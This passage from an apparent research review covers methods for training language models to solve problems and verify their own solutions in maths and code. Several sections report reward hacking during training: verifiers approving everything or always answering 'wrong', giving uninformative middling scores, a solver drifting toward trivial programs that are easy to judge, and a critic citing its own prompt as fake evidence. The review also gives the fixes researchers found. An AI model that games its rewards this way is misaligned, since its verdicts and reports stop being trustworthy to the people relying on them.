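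Some of the checking also appeared in ordinary solutions. When asked for the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2, the plain RLVR model answered 222 and "verified" it by testing divisibility by 2 and 3. The RISE model answered 2220 and also checked that it ended in 0. Among solutions that contained words such as "verify", RISE's accuracy was 1.7 to 6.5 percentage points higher than plain RLVR's, depending on model size.

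### Making a constant verdict unprofitable

The opposite shortcut appears as the solver improves. Right solutions come to dominate the training data, and a verifier can do well by approving everything. Zhang, Xu and colleagues counter this by paying more for the rarer verdict. If R of the G sampled solutions to a problem are right and W are wrong, then

reward for passing a right solution = 2W ÷ G

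reward for failing a wrong solution = 2R ÷ G

and a mistaken verdict earns nothing. With six right solutions and two wrong ones, passing a right solution earns 0.5 and failing a wrong one earns 1.5. A verifier that passes all eight earns 3 in total, and so does one that fails all eight. A perfect verifier earns 6.

The weights may matter less than this suggests, based on the published formula. GRPO compares several verdicts on the same solution, and all of them carry the same weight, so the weight cancels out when the algorithm divides by the spread of the rewards. The weight still matters when it is zero, which happens when the sampled solutions to a problem are all right or all wrong. The model then learns nothing from judging them, much as if the developer had applied Shi and Jin's filter. The weighted reward still clearly improved judging over a simple 0-or-1 reward in a 7-billion-parameter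 model, though it helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model less.

The larger of the two, based on Qwen2.5-Math, judged 87.2% of its MATH500 solutions correctly, compared with 73.2% for the untrained model and 85.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But 83.6% of its solutions were right, so approving every one would have been nearly as accurate. The smaller model, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, judged 56.7% of its AIME solutions correctly, not far above chance.

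These verdicts were still useful for voting. Each of 16 solutions counted as 1 + α × P("Yes") votes for its answer, where P("Yes") is the model's probability that the solution is correct and α is a constant. This weighting beat a plain majority vote by an average of 0.8 points for the larger model and 3.4 points for the smaller one across five benchmarks. The smaller model's results were sensitive to α. On MATH500, it scored 93.6% with α at 0.1 but 91.0% with α at 1, the same as with a plain majority vote.

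### How much should judging count?

Solving and judging compete for the same parameters, so the weight λ on the judging part of the objective matters. In *From Solving to Verifying*, Wang, Liu and colleagues at Meta (2025) add this weight to GRPO in a method called GRPO-Verif and set it to 0.2. A right solution or verdict earns a reward of +1, a wrong one −1, and an unusable one −1.5. The algorithm compares each verdict with verdicts on other solutions to the same problem, so one verdict per solution is enough.

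With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, solving accuracy was 38.5%, compared with 38.4% for plain GRPO, and judging accuracy rose from 32.9% to 37.1%. Most of that rise came from the AMC23 benchmark, where judging accuracy went from 25.0% to 40.0%, a difference of six verdicts on only 40 problems. The average gain on the other three benchmarks was 0.7 points. A judging accuracy of 37.1% is close to what this model would get by approving all its solutions.

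Sareen and colleagues train a model to judge in the same way as the one-word GenRM verifiers, while reinforcement learning improves its solving. They varied the weight on judging and found that its effect on solving depended on the reinforcement learning algorithm. With GRPO, raising the weight increased judging accuracy from about 50% to 80% but cut solving accuracy from about 54% to 35%. With leave-one-out PPO, a related algorithm that compares each solution with the average of the others, judging improved by a similar amount and solving was best at a weight of about 1. The test set was balanced, so 80% accuracy reflects a real ability to tell right from wrong.

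The model can also write the solution and the verdict in a single answer, which avoids the second prompt. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 if both are right, 0.5 if only the solution is right, 0.25 if only the verdict is right, and 0 otherwise. It trained the same three Qwen2.5 sizes as RISE in 51–71% of RISE's GPU time. Judging accuracy was 2.7 to 5.3 points higher than RISE's, and solving accuracy was 0.4 to 2.2 points higher. Part of the solving gain came from a separate change. Training normally penalises a model for drifting too far from a fixed reference copy, but *FABSVer* replaced that copy with the current model every few passes over the data. Without this change, the two larger models solved slightly fewer problems than RISE's.

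Their reward also favours approval. If a solution has probability p of being correct, the verdict "correct" has an expected reward of p and "incorrect" has an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.25p. The first is higher whenever p is above one third, so a model that maximises this reward will approve answers with p between one third and one half, even though they are more likely wrong than right. Early in training, the models approved nearly everything, and their judging reward rose only because their solutions improved. They began to catch errors once their solving ability levelled off.

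### Letting the verdict decide what happens next

In *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), the model's verdict determines whether the training episode continues, whereas in the methods described so far it only earns a reward. The model attempts a problem, judges its attempt, and writes a second attempt only if its verdict is "wrong". A checker gives each attempt and each verdict a reward of 1 or 0. A revision also gets a bonus if it fixes a wrong answer and a penalty if it spoils a right one. An earlier method, SCoRe, always asks for a second attempt, which can teach a model to repeat its first answer with cosmetic changes. When Jiang and colleagues always asked for a revision, their model quickly began to do the same.

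Each attempt and verdict has to receive only its own reward. When the researchers also credited the verdict with rewards from the second attempt, the verifier learned to output "wrong" every time. A negative verdict leads to another attempt, which may succeed, so the verdict could be rewarded even when it was mistaken. The problem went away when the second attempt's rewards no longer counted toward the verdict.

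PAG is the only one of these designs with both error rates reported on the model's own solutions. On MATH500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model passed 91.2% of its right solutions and 34.2% of its wrong ones. Since 62.2% of its first attempts were right, about 81% of those it passed were right, a verifier gain of 19 points. The 7-billion-parameter model passed 94.2% of its right solutions and 23.6% of its wrong ones, so about 94% of those it passed were right, compared with 80% of all its first attempts. Both models can therefore usefully separate their right solutions from their wrong ones, though the smaller model still accepts about a third of its wrong solutions.

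The smaller model's overall judging accuracy rose from 30.3% to 81.7% with training, but some of that gain came from learning to answer in the expected form rather than from judging better. Before training, the model recognised only 52.9% of right solutions and 4.4% of wrong ones. A verifier that approved everything would have recognised all the right ones, so many of the model's replies probably contained no usable verdict.

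Revising after a negative verdict raised the smaller model's accuracy on MATH500 from 62.2% to 65.2% and the larger model's average over four benchmarks from 36.3% to 38.3%. Using the verdicts to choose among several samples instead beat a majority vote by about 1 to 1.5 points.

### Judging two solutions at once

A verifier that scores solutions one at a time often gives many of them the same high mark. Singh and colleagues describe a programming problem on which a model gave 12 of its 16 solutions a score of 10/10, then picked a program too slow for large inputs. Comparing solutions in pairs revealed the difference in speed, and the model chose a faster one. Pairwise comparison does not always help, however. In another case, the model preferred an elaborate bug fix that broke other behaviour to a simpler one that worked.

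Their training method, part of a system called V1, shows the model two of its own solutions and asks for a score from 1 to 10 for each. A program rescales each score to a value v between 0 and 1 and compares it with the label y, which is 1 if the solution passes all its tests and 0 if not. The reward is the average, over the two solutions, of

1 − |v − y| if |v − y| is at most 0.2, and 0 otherwise

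The cutoff at 0.2 keeps the verifier from giving every solution a middling score. Without it, a score of 0.5 is always 0.5 away from the label, so it earns 0.5 every time. A verifier that cannot yet tell right from wrong would also earn 0.5 on average by guessing 0 or 1, but with more risk, so the reward gives it little push toward confident scores. In training without the cutoff, the verifier gave middling scores to everything, which are useless for choosing a solution. With the cutoff, a score of 0.5 earns nothing, while a confident guess still earns 0.5 on average. In a version that scores one solution at a time, solving collapsed as well when the cutoff was missing.

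The model also gamed the training through its role as solver. If both solutions in a pair are wrong, the verifier earns the full reward by scoring both near zero, which is easiest when they are obviously wrong. The solver drifted towards empty or trivial programs, which earned no reward as solutions but were easy to judge. The published objective doesn't reward the solver for being easy to judge, so the drift presumably came through the weights that the two roles share. Singh and colleagues stopped it by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one right solution. An empty program can then appear only beside a working one, and a solver that writes only empty programs produces no judging reward. As with Shi and Jin's filter, the drawback is that the verifier never practises on the hardest problems.

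Once trained, the model ranks its solutions through a tournament. For 16 solutions, it makes 32 comparisons and mostly pairs solutions with similar running scores, because those comparisons are the most informative. On three programming benchmarks, the model selected a working program 6.5 to 7.3 percentage points more often this way than a model jointly trained on single solutions did.

### Gains at equal compute

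The table summarises the five main designs. "Recent-solutions buffer" is the method of Zhang, Xu and colleagues. Gains are in percentage points over plain RLVR on the same base model unless the table gives another comparison.

| Design | What earns reward | Source of the label | Gain in solving | Gain in judging | Gain from using verdicts at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Right answer; correct prediction of the checker's score | Answer matcher | 0.4 to 1.2 | 22.6 to 47.7 | 0.2 and 1.9 over majority vote (4 samples; 3 and 7 billion parameters) |
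| Recent-solutions buffer | Right answer; right verdict, weighted by rarity | Answer matcher | 0.7 and 3.7 | 14.0 and 18.7 over the untrained model | 0.8 and 3.4 over majority vote (16 samples) |
| GRPO-Verif | Right answer; right verdict at weight 0.2 | Answer matcher | 0.1 | 4.2 | Not reported |
| PAG | Each right attempt and verdict; bonus for successful revision | Answer matcher | 0.6 and 1.6 on the first attempt | 51.4 and 43.2 over the untrained model | 3.0 and 2.0 from revision |
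| V1 | Working program; confident, accurate scores for a pair | Test suite | 2.7 to 8.7 | Not reported separately | 3.6 on one benchmark over plain RLVR with the same tournament |

In the strictest comparison of solving, Singh and colleagues gave V1 and every other method eight sampled texts per problem. Plain RLVR used all eight for solutions, while V1 used four for solutions and four for judging, and V1 solved more problems. Training plain RLVR for longer on fewer samples did not close the gap. Sareen and colleagues gave joint and plain training equal time, and their leave-one-out PPO models solved more problems when they also learned to judge. So, at least in these settings, moving some training from solving to judging can improve solving.

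The other solving gains are harder to attribute to judging. RISE trained on about an eighth more prompts than its baseline, and its gains of around one point are small given that some of the benchmarks have just 30 to 40 problems. GRPO-Verif used more compute than plain GRPO and was no better at solving problems. With the 7-billion-parameter model, PAG's final accuracy was 3.6 points above the plain model's single attempt, but only 1.4 points above a baseline that always wrote two attempts.

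Comparisons at test time need a similar correction, as they did for Heimdall. At the token counts Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured, 16 verdicts use as many tokens as another four to six solutions, which could instead be added to the majority vote. Extra solutions add little once the vote's accuracy has levelled off, so some of the gain would probably remain. V1's solver was also better to begin with, so better judging accounts for only part of its 3.6-point gain.

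All of these models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters. RISE's judging advantage over plain RLVR shrank from 47.7 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 22.6 at 7 billion, partly because the larger model trained with plain RLVR was already a better judge. It is an open question whether joint training would still add much to the far larger models that leading companies deploy.

The tasks are just as narrow. Four of the five designs trained only on mathematics problems with a short known answer, and V1 trained only on programming problems with tests. Even related subjects can be difficult for the trained models. On Minerva Math, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the largest RISE model judged 48.6% of its solutions correctly, which is worse than if it had rejected them all. Sareen and colleagues got better results on graduate-level physics questions, where choosing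 among 512 solutions with the trained verifier was more than 10 points more accurate than with the baseline. Those questions also have known answers, and none of the five designs can train on a problem without a checker to label the solution.

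## Does learning to solve teach a model to judge, and does the reverse hold?

Joint training rewards solving and judging in the same run, so its results cannot show which kind of practice produced which gain. To separate the effects, researchers have to train one copy of a model only to solve and another only to judge, then test both copies on both tasks. In the small models tested so far, practice at judging seems to help solving, but practice at solving does little for judging. Many people would expect solving practice to carry over, since checking seems the easier skill. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares checking to recognising something and solving to recalling it, but also cites work in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

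### One copy solves, the other judges

Chen and colleagues trained two copies each of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Every copy trained for 1,000 steps of GRPO on the same mathematics problems, with eight outputs per prompt. One copy received a reward only for correct answers, and the other only for correct verdicts on its own solutions.

The judging copy needed carefully chosen examples. At every step it wrote eight solutions to each problem, and an answer matcher labelled them right or wrong. The researchers discarded malformed and overlong solutions, along with any problem that the model had got wrong every time. From the rest they drew equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to many different problems.

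Each copy then judged solutions by another model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

| Model size (parameters) | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Solving practice left the smallest model's judging unchanged and made the 3-billion-parameter model worse. Judging practice helped at every size, but its advantage over solving practice fell from 16 points in the smallest model to less than one in the largest. This test therefore gives little reason to expect an asymmetry in bigger models.

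The test has two weaknesses. Chen and colleagues do not report what share of its solutions are correct, so readers cannot tell how well a model that always gave the same verdict would have scored. The test also measures how well a model judges solutions it did not write, and the gap may last longer when a model judges its own. At 7 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues' plain RLVR model was still far worse at judging its own solutions than their jointly trained model.

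Chen and colleagues also tested whether the models' verdicts on their own solutions could improve a majority vote. They sampled 32 solutions per problem from the 1.5-billion-parameter models. Adding the verdicts to the vote raised the judge-trained copy's accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH500 and from 25.8% to 27.2% on OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems. It lowered the solve-trained copy's accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH500 and by 2.2 points on Minerva Math.

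Some practice at solving problems improved the verdicts of GenRM, which also trained on judging solutions, but solving practice seems to be a poor substitute for practice at judging.

### Judging an answer and judging the reasoning

The effect of solving practice on judging may depend on what the verifier reads. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared nine versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. One had only learned to imitate worked examples. Five had also received RLVR training in a single field (mathematics, programming, science, following instructions, or using tools), and three combined the fields in different ways. Each version judged its own work on four benchmarks, once from the final answer alone and once from the reasoning with the final answer removed.

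Across the nine models, solving ability correlated positively with skill at judging final answers (0.63) but negatively with skill at judging reasoning (−0.53). The paper concludes that an intuition for correct answers develops with solving ability, while careful checking of the steps can get worse.

Neither correlation is significant at the 5% level, which with nine models requires a correlation of about 0.67 in either direction. The negative one also depends heavily on the model trained on all five fields at once, which solved well but averaged only 58.1% when judging reasoning. Without that model, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.35, and without the tool-use model as well, about −0.16.

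The positive correlation has a different problem. Much of the apparent improvement in judging could come from the model having more right answers to approve. On the 2024 AIME, the model that had only imitated examples was right in 56.0% of its attempts and judged 72.9% of its final answers correctly. After RLVR in mathematics, it was right in 77.7% and judged 81.2% correctly. A verifier that approved everything would have scored 56.0% and 77.7%, so the model's lead over such a verifier shrank from 17 points to less than 4.

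Some models did get worse at judging reasoning, but probably for more than one reason. RLVR on mathematics slightly raised the score for judging mathematics, from 91.8% to 93.8%, but cut the score on science questions from 73.4% to 56.2%. The model trained on all fields had the worst score, 27.5% on a test of following instructions. The paper suggests that verifiers on this test approve a sensible plan and miss that the finished text breaks the rules. That can't explain most of this model's errors, because it followed the instructions 93.5% of the time, so at least 66% of its verdicts must have been rejections of right responses. The prompt told the verifier to reject when unsure, and the scoring program counted an unreadable verdict as a rejection, so either could be responsible.

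The tool-use model judged reasoning best, averaging 91.1%, although it was a mediocre solver. In training, it had to read the result of each tool call before choosing the next, and *To Mix or To Merge* suggests that this taught it to monitor its own steps. If so, the kind of practice matters more than the amount of solving, which would fit with evidence that models able to write good proofs can still accept bad ones.

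### From judging to solving

More surprisingly, Chen and colleagues found that the copies trained only to judge solved about as many problems as those trained only to solve. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Model size (parameters) | Trained to solve: accuracy | Trained to solve: tokens | Trained to judge: accuracy | Trained to judge: tokens |
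|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 1,604 | 21.7% | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 3,273 | 29.5% | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 4,458 | 38.4% | 1,152 |

The largest judge-trained model matched the solve-trained one with about a quarter of the tokens. Chen and colleagues think it had become better at noticing when a check was needed, and so spent less text on checks that changed nothing. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the models to continue them. The judge-trained model recovered from the mistakes more often than the untrained and solve-trained models.

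This comparison of solving accuracy leaves out the untrained models, so "as good as solving practice" could mean that neither kind of practice improved accuracy much. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the same untrained 7-billion-parameter model, also with 16 attempts per problem. Its prompts differed, so only large differences in the next table are meaningful.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
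|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.7% | 70.9% | 74.7% |
| Minerva Math | 25.0% | 25.3% | 25.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 16.3% | 19.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 5.2% | 18.1% | 11.7% |

The model trained to judge scored about the same as before training on the first two benchmarks, and the model trained to solve scored the same or slightly worse. Both improved on the two AIME exams, where each problem is worth 3.3 points. On the 2025 exam, training to judge produced about half the gain that training to solve did.

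The 2025 AIME deserves extra weight because the model is less likely to have seen it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a closely related model, only the first 60% of each question. It still answered 53.6% of the MATH500 questions correctly but none from the 2025 AIME, probably because its original training data included the MATH500 problems and their solutions.

For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the voting experiment does include an untrained version. A majority vote over 32 solutions got 52.2% of MATH500 problems right with the untrained model, 54.2% after solving practice and 55.2% after judging practice. On OlympiadBench, the figures were 22.4%, 23.4% and 25.8%. Judging practice therefore improved the model's solving by about three percentage points on both benchmarks.

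### Judge first, alternate or mix?

Chen and colleagues compared three schedules for combining training in judging and solving, again with 1,000 steps each. The first mixed both tasks in every step, as in the recent-solutions buffer method. The second trained the model on judging for 400 steps, then on solving for 600. The third followed every few steps of solving with a phase of judging the solutions the model had just written.

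| Schedule | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | 7 billion, AIME 2025 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% | 18.1% |
| Judge only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% | 11.7% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% | 9.8% |
| Judge first, then solve | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% | 12.5% |
| Alternate | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% | 17.7% |

Alternating between solving and judging was the best schedule at two model sizes and practically tied for best at the third. It was the only schedule with judging that kept nearly all of the gain on the 2025 AIME. Mixing the tasks in every step left the largest model worse than training on solving alone did. Chen and colleagues argue that when both tasks share a step, the solving objective dominates the training. The advantages are small, at most 2.5 points over solving alone, and an equal number of steps doesn't mean equal compute, since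 a judging phase adds verdicts to write and learn from.

A short judging phase may be enough because judging improves quickly. When Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve and judge at the same time, the reward for judging rose noticeably faster than the reward for solving. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a similar schedule for a 560-billion-parameter model. The developers start a judging phase only when solving stops improving, and they focus it on hard cases. To discourage shortcuts, they also tie the influence of the verdicts to the quality of the solutions. They report faster training and better solving, but give no figures that isolate the effect of judging.

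### Why would judging practice help solving?

One explanation is that the two tasks share a skill. This is easiest to see when the verifier reads only a final answer, as in the prompts of Chen and colleagues, going by their notation. Such a verifier can do little except solve the problem again and compare. Suppose it is given two hours, the right answer to the pump problem. A model that averages the times gets four and a half hours, rejects the answer and receives no reward. A model that adds the rates gets two hours, approves the answer and receives the full reward. So when the answer is right, the verdict receives the same reward that plain RLVR would give for solving the problem. When the answer is wrong, almost any result the model computes will differ from it and lead to a correct rejection, so these cases teach less about solving.

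The shared skill can't be only this kind of re-solving. The verifier in V1 reads whole programs, and how much it improved at solving depended on how it was trained to judge. Singh and colleagues found that training a model to judge pairs of solutions made it a better solver than training it to judge single solutions, by about 6 points on one programming benchmark.

A simpler possibility is that judging practice helps by keeping answers short. Chen and colleagues capped outputs at 10,240 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter solve-trained model averaged 7,053 tokens on the 2024 AIME, so if the cap also applied in testing, some of its answers were probably cut off before reaching a result. The judge-trained model averaged 1,575 tokens and would rarely have hit the cap. This could explain its lead on that exam and on MATH500. On the 2025 exam, however, the longer answers did better.

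Balanced data is another possible explanation. A model that solves 2.9% of problems, as the smallest solve-trained model did on the 2024 AIME, fails all eight attempts 79% of the time, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. A verifier that is still guessing on an even mix gets eight identical rewards less than 1% of the time, so judging gives a weak solver far more to learn from. For a model that solves 38% of problems, a group of eight is uniform only about 2% of the time, and the advantage disappears. The results fit this pattern. Judging practice beat solving practice by 1.5 points in the smallest model and 1.0 in the next, but lost by 0.5 in the largest.

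Some of the gain may not come from learning to judge. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that even random rewards sharply raised the MATH500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, apparently by helping it retrieve answers it had memorised. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards steadily improved performance.

### What a test on larger models would need

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence from a larger model in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*. They trained a 36-billion-parameter ByteDance model on competitive programming, first teaching it to judge about 160,000 programs written by earlier solvers, with labels from test suites. The share of approved programs that were correct rose from about 78% to 89%, while the model still approved about 96% of the correct ones. They then trained this model to solve problems.

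As training went on, accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of answer length:

accuracy ≈ a + b × ln(average tokens per answer)

This can separate better reasoning from a change in length. A model that only writes longer answers moves along the line, while one that reasons better at the same length has a higher line. Learning to judge first raised the line. At about 70,000 tokens per answer, the model that learned to judge first solved about 38% of 456 hard problems, compared with 33% for one trained only to solve, so answer length can't explain the gap. But that model also had more training in total, and Zhang, Guo and colleagues did not give the other model the same amount of extra solving practice.

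A decisive experiment would start with a large model that already solves problems well. It would train one version only to solve, one only to judge, and one to alternate between the two, along with a control for each explanation. Every version would get the same total computing time.

| Explanation | Control run | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared skill | Judging practice with randomly shuffled labels | True labels improve solving, shuffled ones do not |
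| Shorter answers | Solving practice with a penalty on length | The judge-trained model's advantage disappears |
| Balanced data | Solving practice on problems the model gets right about half the time | The judge-trained model's advantage disappears |

The problems would have to be newer than the model's training data. To measure judging fairly, every version should judge its own solutions and a shared set, half of them correct. The researchers should report false acceptances and false rejections separately. These runs would take a lot of compute. Zhang, Guo and colleagues report that at about 100,000 tokens per answer, one training step took around four hours on 256 GPUs.

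## How can a model learn to find the error as well as give the verdict?

As the pump problem showed, a verifier that learns only from correctness labels can earn the full reward with an invented fault. Strong systems also reach right verdicts without finding the fault. *FaithSieve* (2026) tested a proof checker built on GPT-5.4 on 350 olympiad proofs, counting a result as correct only if the checker gave the right verdict and located the first error. The checker failed on 65 proofs. It accepted 8 flawed proofs and rejected 14 sound ones, and in the other 43 it gave the right verdict but put the first error in the wrong place.

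Good critiques are hard to reward because no program can check whether a critique in ordinary prose is sound. Wu and Raghunathan get around this with reference solutions. They observed that a model often misses the flaw in a plausible solution when it sees only the problem and that solution, but does better when the prompt also contains a correct solution. GenRM also used reference solutions to write its training rationales. Self-trained verification (STV) turns the advantage of seeing a reference solution into a training signal for every word of a critique.

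### A teacher with the reference in its prompt

STV uses one base model in two roles. The student is the verifier that the developer wants to train, and its prompt contains only the problem and a solution. The teacher is the same model with the reference solution added to the prompt. Training goes through these steps:

1. The solver writes a solution to a problem that has a reference solution.
2. The student writes a critique of the solution and a verdict.
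3. The teacher reads the student's critique and, at each point in it, gives a probability for every possible next word.
4. The training algorithm moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. An automatic checker labels the solution, and the student also earns a reward if its verdict matches the label.

After training, the developer discards the teacher, and the student judges solutions without any reference. In outline, training minimises

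loss = average gap between teacher and student − λ × verdict reward

where λ sets how much the verdict counts. A common way to measure the gap at one word is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

gap = sum over possible next words w of P_teacher(w) × ln(P_teacher(w) ÷ P_student(w))

Suppose the student is judging the pump solution and has written "The mistake is that the solution". For the next word, the student gives "averages" a probability of 0.3 and "rounds" 0.7. The teacher's prompt contains a solution that adds the rates, so the teacher gives "averages" 0.8 and "rounds" 0.2. The gap is 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.7), or about 0.53, and it would be zero if the two sets of probabilities matched. Reducing the gap makes the student more likely to name the real mistake.

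### Why stored critiques did not work

A simpler method is to have the teacher write critiques and fine-tune the student to imitate them. Wu and Raghunathan tried this and found no gain. The two methods differ in whose text the student trains on. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) contrasts classic distillation, in which a student learns to match a teacher's text, with on-policy distillation, in which the teacher's probabilities correct the student's own text.

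This difference probably explains the result. A stored critique might open with the point that the rates should add, which the teacher could take straight from the reference. Imitation teaches the student how to continue from that opening, but without the reference the student may rarely write such an opening. The stored critiques then give it little practice in continuing from the openings it does write. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own openings, including the bad ones. If the student has just endorsed a false step, the teacher can still raise the probability of a word such as "but".

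Imitation is not always useless. GenRM's verifiers learned from stored rationales, though on grade-school problems.

### Results on problems the solver usually fails

Wu and Raghunathan tested STV on two sets of about 150 competition problems each. In their sampling, Qwen3-8B never solved any problem in the "hardest" set and solved each problem in the "hard" set less than 20% of the time. For each problem, they ran 32 separate verify-and-refine loops. A loop ended when the verifier accepted a solution or after 20 rounds.

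With an untrained verifier, accuracy soon stopped rising. STV roughly doubled the final accuracy. A version of meta-verification with GPT-5.2 scoring the critiques helped only marginally, as did the verdict-only reinforcement learning described earlier. Qwen3-8B with the STV verifier also beat a single attempt by Qwen3-32B, which is four times its size. The smaller model used far more computing time in that comparison, but the loop also beat best-of-N with the same number of solutions per problem.

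The gains in science were larger. SciKnowEval is a benchmark of questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science, and the researchers split it by difficulty in the same way.

| Question set | Qwen3-8B in the loop, before STV | Qwen3-8B in the loop, after STV | Qwen3-235B, no verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 1.5% | 21.0% | 8.0% |
| Hard | 11.4% | 42.4% | 23.6% |

Wu and Raghunathan say these figures come from applying the same recipe to SciKnowEval, which implies that they trained a verifier on science questions with reference answers rather than testing whether one trained on mathematics also worked on science. They list code and open-ended reasoning among the areas where nobody yet knows whether the method works.

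When the trained verifier and an untrained one accepted the same share of solutions (equal coverage), the trained verifier's precision, the share of accepted solutions that are right, was three to five times as high. For example, if 2 of the 20 solutions an untrained verifier accepts are right, 6 to 10 of the 20 the trained verifier accepts would be right.

Precision also rose with each round of the loop. With an untrained verifier, the scores rose each round but accuracy did not, because the solver was finding wrong solutions that looked more convincing.

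To measure the value of the critiques alone, the researchers replaced the verifier's verdicts with the true labels and changed only the critiques. On the hard set, untrained critiques raised accuracy by 5.2% over giving the solver only a verdict, and trained critiques added another 3.2%. So STV does improve the critiques, but this gain is modest compared with the doubling in the full loop, which suggests that much of that improvement came from better verdicts. If so, learning to look for errors improved the verdicts more than rewarding the verdicts did.

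### Two critiques of the same wrong answer

One problem in the study is to count the triples of whole numbers (a, b, c), each from 1 to 5, for which the product (a + b)(a + c)(b + c) is not divisible by 4. The right answer is 48, but the solver answered 54. According to both critiques, it had assumed that all three sums must be odd for the product not to be divisible by 4.

In fact, the three sums can never all be odd, because they add up to 2(a + b + c), which is even. Either all three are even, and the product is divisible by 8, or exactly one is even, and the product is divisible by 4 only if that sum is. The two numbers in the even sum are both odd or both even, and the third number has the opposite parity. There are 5 ordered pairs of odd numbers whose sum is not a multiple of 4, such as (1, 1) and (1, 5), and 2 even choices for the third number. There are 2 such pairs of even numbers,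 (2, 4) and (4, 2), and 3 odd choices for the third. The third number can be a, b or c, so the total is 3 × (5 × 2 + 2 × 3) = 48.

The untrained verifier rejected the answer of 54. In its critique, it first questioned the solver's assumption, then dropped the objection, recomputed the count as 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54, and concluded that the answer was right. The verdict matches the label and gets full marks, but a solver that followed the critique would keep its wrong answer.

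The STV verifier also rejected the answer and focused on the false assumption as the error, directing the solver to the cases with even factors. Its explanation was muddled, though, and one of the cases it listed had two factors that are even "but not both divisible by 2", which is impossible. The critique pointed to the right part of the argument but didn't show how to repair it.

In another example, a sequence starts with the numbers 1 to 2,020, and each later term is the average of the previous 2,020. The solver assumed that the sequence settles at the plain average of the starting numbers and answered 1,010. The untrained verifier accepted this answer. The STV verifier rejected it and named the assumption, but did not explain why it was wrong. Later starting terms count for more because they stay in the averages longer, so the correct answer is 1,347.

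### How good is the teacher?

STV depends on the teacher knowing more than the student about where a solution fails. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested how well models find errors when given a reference solution. They collected Qwen3-1.7B's wrong solutions to logic puzzles and competition problems, and had other models mark and confirm the sentences where the reasoning went wrong. They then gave critic models the problem, the wrong solution and the reference, told them the solution contained a mistake, and let each quote up to five suspect passages.

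GPT-5.2 quoted a passage within five sentences of a confirmed error in 57–67% of the solutions, depending on the task. Qwen3-8B, the model size used in Wu and Raghunathan's main experiments, did so in 22–27%, and Qwen3-1.7B did so in 18–21% of its own solutions. The small models sometimes failed because they paraphrased a passage instead of quoting it. But a reference can also let a critic appear informed without finding anything. In one case, Qwen3-1.7B reported the correct answer from the reference, and quoted the solver's final answer and a line of its own prompt as evidence of the errors.

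A poor critic can still be a useful teacher if it is better than the student. The same study raises a further doubt, because the STV teacher never writes a critique and only assigns probabilities to the student's text. Maniparambil and colleagues examined a related method for training solvers, in which a teacher with the reference in its prompt assigns probabilities to the words of a solution. They compared how much the reference changed these probabilities just after the first error with how much it changed them after earlier correct sentences. Across three models and three tasks, the difference was between −0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations, so the reference changed the probabilities about as much after an error as after a correct sentence. When the prompt contained a critique by GPT-5.2 instead of the reference, the difference was between 0.63 and 1.20.

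They conclude that a model has to search for an error, and that it searches only when it writes. This fits with STV working better on verifiers than similar methods might on solvers. The STV teacher scores a critique, so the student has already begun the search, and the next word often determines which fault it names.

The reference may also matter less than it seems. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found that solvers could improve without the correct reference, and that on several mathematics benchmarks the solution to a different problem worked better than the correct one. They suggest that such training may partly recover skills the model already had. The same control could be applied to STV. If a teacher with an unrelated solution in its prompt produced an equally good verifier, the gains could not come from comparing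 the attempt with a correct solution.

### Small verifiers for larger solvers

A verify-and-refine loop runs the verifier at every round, so the loop needs less compute if the verifier is smaller. Wu and Raghunathan trained verifiers of different sizes to judge solutions by the 8-billion-parameter solver. After STV, a 4-billion-parameter verifier was about as good as an 8-billion-parameter one trained the same way. A 1.7-billion-parameter verifier matched the untrained 8-billion-parameter model. The untrained model was a weak baseline because it often accepted wrong solutions, but the match means that training made up for a nearly fivefold difference in size.

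Using a larger verifier is a less dependable remedy. Lu and colleagues found that prompted verifiers became more accurate overall as they grew, but that their false acceptance rate changed inconsistently and often rose.

Pandit and colleagues had three leading models check their own solutions step by step. The models consistently judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. A verifier that approved every step would score the same on both measures, so the difference reflects some skill at catching errors.

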